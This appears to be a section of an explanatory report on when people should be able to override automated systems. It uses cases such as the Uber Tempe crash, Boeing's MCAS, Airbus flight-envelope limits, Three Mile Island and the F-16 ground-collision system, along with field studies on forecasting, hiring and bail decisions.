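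### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

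| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Begins looking down at the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
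| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also wasn't designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and otherwise it relied on the operator.

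Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken control 3 seconds later, close to the average in the meta-analysis. She could evidently respond to a timely alert, but the alert for the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use. She began steering within about a second of looking up, which is fast enough by ordinary standards, but she looked up several seconds too late.

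An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. Investigators found that the operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact, at about 107 m. The car was traveling at roughly 20 m/s. A driver who needed 2.7 seconds to respond would have covered about 53 m before braking and another 28 m while braking at 7 m/s². The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator could likely have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

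The case fits Endsley's conundrum fairly well. The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. A second person might have noticed Herzberg or the operator's phone.

Besides an attentive operator, the car lacked Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the results suggest that Uber relied on a person for a task that existing technology might have done better.

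### Patriot and Aegis

Air defense crews may have only seconds to decide whether to fire, and a wrong decision either way can kill people. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can launch defensive missiles. Each has modes ranging from manual identification of targets to automatic firing, which a person can halt. The crew can therefore be in the loop or on the loop, depending on the mode.

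Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used these similar systems. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Critics later faulted the Army's training for emphasizing rote drills over judgment. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, it misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died.

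In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person who could have vetoed the attack on a wrongly identified target approved it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A 2005 review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board also blamed Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures, so bias was only part of the explanation.

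The Navy gave people a larger role. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment that tells friends from enemies might be malfunctioning.

That approach has its own risk. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels and had intelligence warnings of an attack, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship the year before. Under that pressure, they misread or overlooked correct information on their displays.

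Training and procedure seem to have influenced which mistake the crews made. Patriot crews accepted a machine's error, while the Vincennes crew failed to use a machine's correct answer. These incidents suggest that telling operators to trust a system more, or less, can replace one kind of error with another. They are too few, and the threats the two services faced too different, to show which service had the safer policy. Crews with only seconds to decide don't have time to reconstruct the evidence for a target's identity, so they need displays that make it easy to check.

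### Keeping people ready

Driver monitoring is meant to detect inattention before a takeover becomes necessary. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to check for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. The car then waits another 10 seconds for a response, so it could drive on for 55 seconds after the driver lost consciousness before beginning to stop. That delay is reasonable only if the car can handle the road by itself until then. Monitoring also detects open eyes more reliably than it detects whether the driver understands the traffic.

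**Graded alerts** start gently and become more insistent. Adding sound or vibration to a visual warning tends to shorten response times, but a louder alarm doesn't guarantee a response. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The crew of Flight 447 had more warnings than they could make sense of, so designers also need to decide which warnings to leave out.

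Some researchers also propose varying the time budget, asking a distracted driver to take over earlier than an attentive one. This seems sensible for roadwork that the car can detect far ahead, but it doesn't help with a hazard that appears 3 seconds away.

**Shared control** avoids an abrupt handover by letting the person and the machine both contribute for a time. The car might continue to steer gently while the driver's hands return to the wheel, or keep its emergency braking active after the driver takes over. Designers must decide what happens when the two give conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible partly because the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving. Aircraft designers face a similar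 problem when they limit what a pilot's controls can do.

**Regular manual practice** is the most direct way to counter skill loss. Drivers in the meta-analysis responded a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, but the comparison shows only the benefit of recent experience in an experiment, not of practice over years. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practice navigating and diagnosing faults without the automation's help. Ordinary drivers have no equivalent of an airline's simulator sessions, and a few calm minutes of manual driving wouldn't prepare them for a sudden failure.

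Each of these measures can make a takeover more likely to succeed, but none can get a sleeping passenger ready to drive within 3 seconds. If a car allows its occupants to sleep, the manufacturer has to build it to handle its own failures, as Google concluded when it dropped driver takeover from its design.

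## Who prevails when person and machine disagree

An alert pilot who acts in time can still fail to regain control if the aircraft's computers give priority to their own commands. Flight controls are useful for studying override authority because investigators have reconstructed many conflicts second by second and the two largest airliner manufacturers have chosen different rules.

### Hard and soft limits

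In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Designers can program the computers to block or resist a command that would take the aircraft outside its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely.

Airbus uses **hard limits**, which the pilot can't exceed. In normal operation, an A320's computers limit the bank angle to 67° and the load to 2.5 times the force of gravity. They also stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, or lose lift. Boeing uses **soft limits**, which a pilot can exceed with deliberate extra effort, or "insist", as Kahn and colleagues put it. When a 777 banks past about 35°, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but the pilot can still turn it to bank farther.

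Hard limits protect pilots from mistakes they might make in a hurry. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how sharply the aircraft can climb. Soft limits leave room for emergencies that the designers didn't foresee, in which damaging the aircraft may be better than crashing it. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The recovery subjected it to about 5 g, twice its design limit, and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. A hard limit might have left too little room to pull out of the dive, but it might also have prevented the dive.

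The two philosophies are more similar than they sound. Kahn and colleagues reproduce a summary of both, which includes an Airbus rule that automation must not work against the pilot within the normal envelope unless safety absolutely requires it. Both companies also hold the crew responsible for the flight.

### Accident records

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is inherently better, and that both work when manufacturers and airlines apply them consistently in design, training and operation. Airbus's annual accident figures show that loss of control is much rarer on jets with envelope protection than on the generation before them. But Airbus includes Boeing's 777 and 787 in the protected group, so the figures support having limits but don't show whether they should be hard or soft.

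A single accident can support both sides. In January 2009 a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese, and its captain landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB found that the hard limits allowed him to pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but also that the software weakened his nose-up commands just before the aircraft touched the water.

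A hard limit needs good data. On Air France Flight 447, the inconsistent speed readings also led the Airbus's computers to switch off the protection that would normally have stopped the crew from stalling the aircraft.

### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a pilot can have formal authority but lose it in practice. Boeing developed the MAX after Airbus announced a more efficient A320. It fitted larger engines to its existing 737 and mounted them higher and farther forward. In some unusual maneuvers, such as the approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

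MCAS acted on the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Tilting the stabilizer pushes the aircraft's nose up or down. Pilots tilt it, or "trim" it, with thumb switches so they don't have to hold a constant force on the column. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the back of the stabilizer.

*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) describes the original design of MCAS. The system operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

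One MCAS command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5° at 0.27° per second, which took about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switches. But releasing them reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. MCAS issued each new command without accounting for how far the stabilizer had already moved. For example, if MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5° each time and the pilot trims back 1.5°, it is 4° out of position after four rounds, even though the pilot has countered every command. The FAA found that repeated commands could create an imbalance too large for the elevators to correct.

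Pulling back on the control column didn't stop MCAS. Earlier 737s had a switch beneath the cockpit floor that cut off the electric trim when a pilot moved the column against it. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain that Boeing disabled this switch while MCAS was active. Boeing did this because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. But a pilot who saw the trim running away couldn't tell whether the autopilot or MCAS was causing it, and pulling back would stop it only if it was the autopilot. Satcom Guru's *connecting dots from command to action* (2019) adds that MCAS tripled the trim rate, so any runaway developed faster.

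The pilots' last resort for stopping MCAS on the 737 MAX was a pair of cutout switches between their seats. According to HeraldNet's *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, one switch on the previous model could disable the thumb switches that pilots used for electric trim, and the other could disable only the automatic trim. On the MAX, either switch turned off both, so pilots who stopped MCAS this way also lost their electric trim and had to turn a wheel connected to the stabilizer by cables.

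### What the crews tried

On October 28, 2018, MCAS activated on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta because of a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just installed. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

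The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610. Barshi and colleagues reconstruct what its crew did:

1. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Alerts about speed and altitude followed.
2. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they completed it.
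3. They raised the flaps, without knowing that this armed MCAS.
4. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain lowered the flaps again and retrimmed. Leaving them down would have kept MCAS from reactivating, but the flaps went back up.
5. The captain used the thumb switches to counter 21 successive activations, apparently without telling the first officer.
6. He then handed over control. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

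The pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing's manuals for them didn't mention it.

After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure that relied on the cutout switches. The agency had concluded from the October 28 flight that an average crew with no prior awareness of the fault could handle it. This inference was weak because it rested on a single flight, especially since a third pilot on that flight had identified the remedy.

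On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off. The crew tried and failed to keep the autopilot engaged, and MCAS activated four times, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, but they had only partly corrected the trim beforehand, and the engines were still at takeoff power. As the aircraft sped up, the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

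Peter Lemme, the engineer who writes Satcom Guru, argues in KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* that the old switches would have given this crew another chance. That seems right, because the crew could have restored their thumb switches without restoring MCAS. It is much less certain that they would have thought of this in the time they had.

Boeing's design wasn't the only cause. Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated and nobody caught during installation. Still, FlightGlobal notes that Boeing at first defended the design, insisting that pilots could disable MCAS with established procedures. The procedures existed, but they required a crew to diagnose the fault amid several misleading alarms and then fly without the control they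 most needed.

### Boeing's reasons

The clearest evidence of Boeing's motives is how it described MCAS. In a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", according to minutes the House committee obtained. The committee found that Boeing had tried to avoid that impact and the added cost. Within hours of program leaders approving a redesign of MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

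Boeing replied that it had told regulators and customers about MCAS many times and had expressly described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing hadn't hidden MCAS from regulators, but accused it of downplaying the system. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The minutes and the manual request are documented regardless of who compiled them.

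These documents show that Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, and pilots can hardly override a system properly if they don't know about it. They don't show that Boeing weakened the pilots' override to save money. The change to the column switch followed from what MCAS was meant to do, and Lemme writes that some of the reasons for redesigning the cutout switches "are not apparent to me".

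Boeing also underestimated how hard an MCAS failure would be for pilots to handle. Its hazard analysis rated an unintended activation as "major", a category that didn't require the more rigorous failure analyses, according to Indonesian findings reproduced by AirInsight. Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the failure with the column alone. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The committee says that Boeing never told the FAA. Research on takeover times suggests that ten seconds isn't extraordinary for someone who first has to work out what is wrong, though it is long for a prepared pilot.

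### The redesign

The FAA approved a new version of MCAS in November 2020.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Uses one at a time | Compares two and doesn't activate if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Repetition | Can activate again after the pilot releases the thumb switches | Activates once until the angle of attack has fallen again |
| Total movement | Up to 2.5° per command, with no overall limit | Up to 2.5° per event, and stops while the elevators can still control the aircraft |
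| Alert that the sensors disagree | Works only if the airline bought an optional display | Standard |

Boeing also added a monitor that shuts down faulty trim commands from the flight computers and revised or added eight crew procedures. Pilots had to complete special training before flying the MAX again.

Most of these changes limit what the machine can do rather than giving the pilot a stronger way to stop it. The FAA's stated aim was that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system should not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This is a sound principle for any override that a surprised person would have to use in seconds.

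### False data on Qantas Flight 72

Airbus's hard limits can also act on false data, even when an aircraft has more than two sensors. On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief bursts of wrong values. The flight computers treated some of these as a dangerously high angle of attack and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not seem to respond.

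The aircraft responded a moment later and he recovered, but it pitched down again less than three minutes afterward. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, many because they weren't wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely.

Airbus had planned for false readings. When one sensor's value jumped away from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second jump came just as that period ended, the computers could accept the false value as real. Airbus rewrote the software, although the ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340.

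On a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao in November 2014, two of the three sensors froze at similar angles, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The computers then pushed the nose down while the pilots held their sticks back. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before it leveled off. The crew later switched off one of the air data units, which removed the hard limit and ended the conflict. Comparing sensors, as the redesigned MCAS does, therefore protects against one bad sensor but not against two that are wrong in the same way.

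The Lufthansa pilots could override a single command only indirectly, by switching off a unit, and they had to know which one. A hard limit can work well for millions of hours and still need a simple override.

### When the machine was right

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet collided above Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

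An air traffic controller in Switzerland was working alone at two screens, with some of his warning equipment and telephone lines out of service for maintenance. About 43 seconds before a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided, he noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command to climb. They kept descending, and the controller, who couldn't see the TCAS command, repeated his instruction. The DHL crew also descended, following the command from their own TCAS.

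This override was wrong, and it made the DHL crew's obedience dangerous, because TCAS protects both aircraft only if each crew follows its part of the plan. The guidance the Russian crew had been given helps explain their decision. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew's own manual gave great weight to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise.

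At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode the machine. Early on March 28, 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce the reactor's pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and pushed some 1,000 gallons (3,800 liters) of water a minute into the reactor system. The operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure, which they had been trained never to let fill. Within a few minutes they shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. But with the valve open, the level in the tank no longer showed how much water covered the fuel. Roughly half the reactor core melted.

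A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also blamed their training, the control room and the companies involved. In 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio had cut back the same cooling after a valve stuck. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned colleagues about this, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

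These accidents resemble the MAX crashes more than they first appear to. At Three Mile Island, as on Flight 610, people acted on a misleading reading and had no quick way to check it, though at Three Mile Island the pumps happened to be doing the right thing. Regulators still let operators override such pumps, but told those at similar reactors to leave them running until specified readings showed that it was safe to reduce the flow.

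### Avoiding the ground

A fighter pilot may be unable to use an override. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and cause a blackout, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for such cases, and the Air Force began installing it in F-16s in 2014.

The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. In a cockpit video released in 2016, a student pilot blacks out during a hard turn and the jet dives. His instructor tells him to recover, and the system begins pulling up before he wakes.

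The pilot can override the system. Its developers ranked their goals in an unusual order: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time a conscious pilot would normally have acted. Acting earlier would leave more margin but interrupt deliberate low flying, which might lead pilots to switch the system off.

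By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. They have an interest in a high count, but flight recordings make these rescues easier to verify than most claims of prevented accidents. The system also satisfies Jalaeian and colleagues' rule that users must always be able to override, and it works even when the pilot is unconscious.

### "Wrong, strong, and silent"

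In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, the safety researchers Dekker and Woods (2024) use the MAX crashes to warn about a wider class of machines. A system is *strong* if it has the authority to act on its own, and *silent* if people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next. It is *wrong* when its actions fit its model of the world but the model doesn't match reality. MCAS did what would have been right if the aircraft's nose had been too high, but the aircraft was flying normally.

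In 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that take their instructions too literally. A later argument builds on his warning, adding that machines are also dangerous when they are difficult to direct. On this view, an off switch isn't enough, because people also need ways to redirect a system before they have to do the whole task by hand. As automation takes over more of a task, returning to manual control may become impossible.

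Dekker and Woods also object to the defense that automation "didn't fail" when its software did what the designers specified. They argue that the sensors, alerts and means of intervening are all part of the system, and that engineers who leave these out will overestimate its reliability. They want designers to treat misbehavior by strong, silent automation as a top-level failure in every risk analysis.

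Their account of the MAX is persuasive, though they overstate one detail. They write that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than pilots could counter with their thumb switches, yet the Lion Air captain countered it 21 times. More seriously, they reason from accidents, which can show how strong automation causes harm but not how often it prevents harm, as the F-16 system does, and that system is about as strong as automation gets. They also assert, without a cost estimate, that better design is worth its short-term price.

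Their recommendation survives these objections. The F-16 system is strong, but its pilots know that it exists, feel it act, and can stop it.

### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on who is more likely to be right when the two disagree, which isn't the same as who is right more often overall. Suppose a machine correctly judges whether an aircraft is in danger 99% of the time, a pilot does so 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the machine is right in 4.95% of cases (0.99 × 0.05), and only the pilot is right in 0.95% (0.01 × 0.95), so the machine is right in about 84% of disagreements. The machine should prevail if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but the pilot should prevail if wrongly obeying the machine does more than about five times as much harm as wrongly obeying the pilot.

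If a sensor fails and the machine is right only half the time, the pilot is right in 95% of disagreements. This is a good reason to shift authority to the pilot when the data become unreliable, as Airbus's computers do, provided that the machine can detect the problem and the pilot is ready to take over. The computers on Flight 72 did not detect the problem, and the pilots of Flight 447 were not ready.

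Designers have several ways to divide authority, and they can combine them:

| Option | Who prevails | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The machine | Prevents a hurried mistake | Leaves no quick remedy when the data are false |
| Soft limit | The person, after extra effort | Allows for emergencies nobody foresaw | Lets a determined person make a serious mistake |
| Time-limited override | The person, for a set period or while holding a control | Restores protection if the person forgets | The machine may resume while the fault remains |
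| Logged override | The person, with a record of what happened | Lets others find the fault or review the decision | Fear of blame may discourage a justified override |

A time-limited override suits a brief exception, such as when a truck driver wants the brake assistant to ignore one car cutting in. It is dangerous when the machine is faulty. The original MCAS in effect gave pilots such an override, because it resumed five seconds after they released the thumb switches, and nobody had told them about the limit. A safer time-limited override would show when the machine is about to resume and let the person extend the override.

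A log can be useful even if the override worked perfectly. US pilots may break any flight rule without permission as far as an emergency requires, but the FAA can ask for a written report afterward. On October 28, 2018, the Lion Air crew stopped runaway trim with the cutout switches, their manual override, but left this out of the maintenance log. The mechanics and the crew who flew the aircraft the next morning could have learned what happened from an automatic entry.

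## Whether overrides improve results

A person can notice a problem, override the machine in time and still make things worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. Overrides improve results overall only if the benefit of correcting the machine's errors outweighs the harm of overruling its correct decisions.

### A simple model

The average net benefit of an override, per decision, is:

m·h·L − (1 − m)·f·C − K

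In the first term, which covers corrections, *m* is the machine's error rate, *h* is the chance that a person catches and corrects an error, and *L* is the loss each correction avoids. In the second, which covers wrongful overrides, *f* is the share of the machine's correct decisions that a person overrides, and *C* is the loss from each one. *K* is the cost of the override itself, such as reviewers' wages.

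Suppose, for illustration, that K is zero, a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, and its supervisor corrects half the errors but also overrides 1% of the correct decisions. In a million decisions, the supervisor corrects 500 errors and spoils 9,990 correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding does about 20 times as much harm as good. If the machine's errors are 100 times as harmful as wrongful overrides, it does about five times as much good as harm. The harm and good are equal when the machine's errors are about 20 times as harmful.

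| Illustrative case, per million decisions | Benefit of corrections | Cost of wrongful overrides | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally costly (L = C) | 500 C | 9,990 C | −9,490 C |
| Machine's errors far costlier (L = 100C) | 50,000 C | 9,990 C | +40,010 C |
| L = 100C, but the person catches only 5% of errors | 5,000 C | 9,990 C | −4,990 C |
| L = C, but the machine errs 5% of the time | 25,000 C | 9,500 C | +15,500 C |

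In the first case, correct decisions are so common that fewer than 5% of the supervisor's overrides are right, even though the supervisor leaves 99% of correct decisions alone.

The model treats *h* and *f* as separate, although a more suspicious supervisor will usually catch more errors and also overturn more correct decisions. If Endsley is right about the automation conundrum, *h* also falls as the machine improves. The model counts only outcomes, so it leaves out any value people place on having a human decide.

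An emergency stop can be worth having even if people rarely use it well, but a routine veto needs someone who is good at using it. Most field studies are about routine vetoes.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

Companies forecast demand for each product to decide how much to make or stock. Software usually produces the first forecast, and staff can change it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies: a retailer and makers of drugs, food and household products.

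An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports that staff at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. Their changes improved accuracy on average, but *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) puts the reduction in average error at only 3.6 percentage points. Small changes often made the forecast worse, while large ones tended to help, probably because a planner needs a good reason, such as a coming promotion, to risk a large change.

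More than a third of upward changes should have been downward, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute mainly to optimism. The manufacturers would have cut the average error by more than 20 points if they had banned only upward changes.

These reviews also took time, which is the *K* in the model. The drug company held 17 forecast meetings a month, using about 80 hours of managers' time.

When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not how much the shop would probably sell, and a sensible precaution can look like a mistake when it is measured against sales. The retailer couldn't tell whether the precaution was sensible, because the staff had not defined what they were forecasting or checked whether their changes led to too much stock.

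Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. The researchers found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

### Hiring against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

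The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after the firm had paid for weeks of training. Among the 445 managers, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter.

Exceptions also reduced the benefit of the test. The test lengthened workers' stays by roughly 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

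In the firms that measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter tenure to get more productive workers. A more serious concern is that the researchers had no data on job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have ignored the test. This explanation is less likely because the results held in groups with enough green applicants to fill every job. But exceptions weren't random, so other differences between managers could still explain the results.

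### Two retail experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of overrides from the habits of the people who use them most. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) describe an experiment that a car parts retailer ran on its own merchants, who could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

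Products in their growth stage were an exception to the average. Merchants' overrides made these products more profitable but made mature and declining ones less so. A newer product has a short sales history, so the software has less data to learn from and a merchant's knowledge of the market is probably more useful.

A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), letting merchants change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. Kesavan and colleagues classed only 521 of the 17,476 products in the sample as growing, so new products probably don't account for the whole gain.

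The results may differ because the merchants intervened at different points. A merchant who corrects the forecast supplies information about demand and leaves the algorithm to work out how much to stock, while one who overrules the final decision has to judge both demand and stock. In Herrmann's scheme, changing the input is a level 3 intervention and changing one order is level 2, so the more demanding level 3 override may sometimes work better. However, the experiments may have differed in other ways, and neither tested this idea directly.

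The later experiment also confirmed that a more accurate forecast is not necessarily more profitable. The forecasting studies measured accuracy, so they may understate or overstate what the changes were worth to the companies.

### Bail judges

In many US courts, judges receive an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm estimated the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

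It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped, partly because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she chooses them well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared her results with those expected from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

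The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, the researchers could estimate this from differences between lenient and strict judges. In effect, they projected what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given score.

The judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

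The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court couldn't identify them by counting overrides. They seem to have differed from the others in their use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

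Letting only the best judges override would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with tens of thousands of cases. Training judges to focus on relevant information might be more practical, though the study didn't test it.

These results come from one city, and new arrests depend partly on where police patrol, though counting only missed court dates gave similar results. The method also depends on bail judges having a single legal goal, to release most people while minimizing misconduct. When sentencing, judges may legitimately pursue several goals, so departing from a risk score there isn't necessarily a mistake.

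### Doctors, and people working with AI

Angelova and colleagues also summarize medical research, which has mixed findings. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more. Both studies concern written guidelines, so they are only indirect evidence about overriding a machine.

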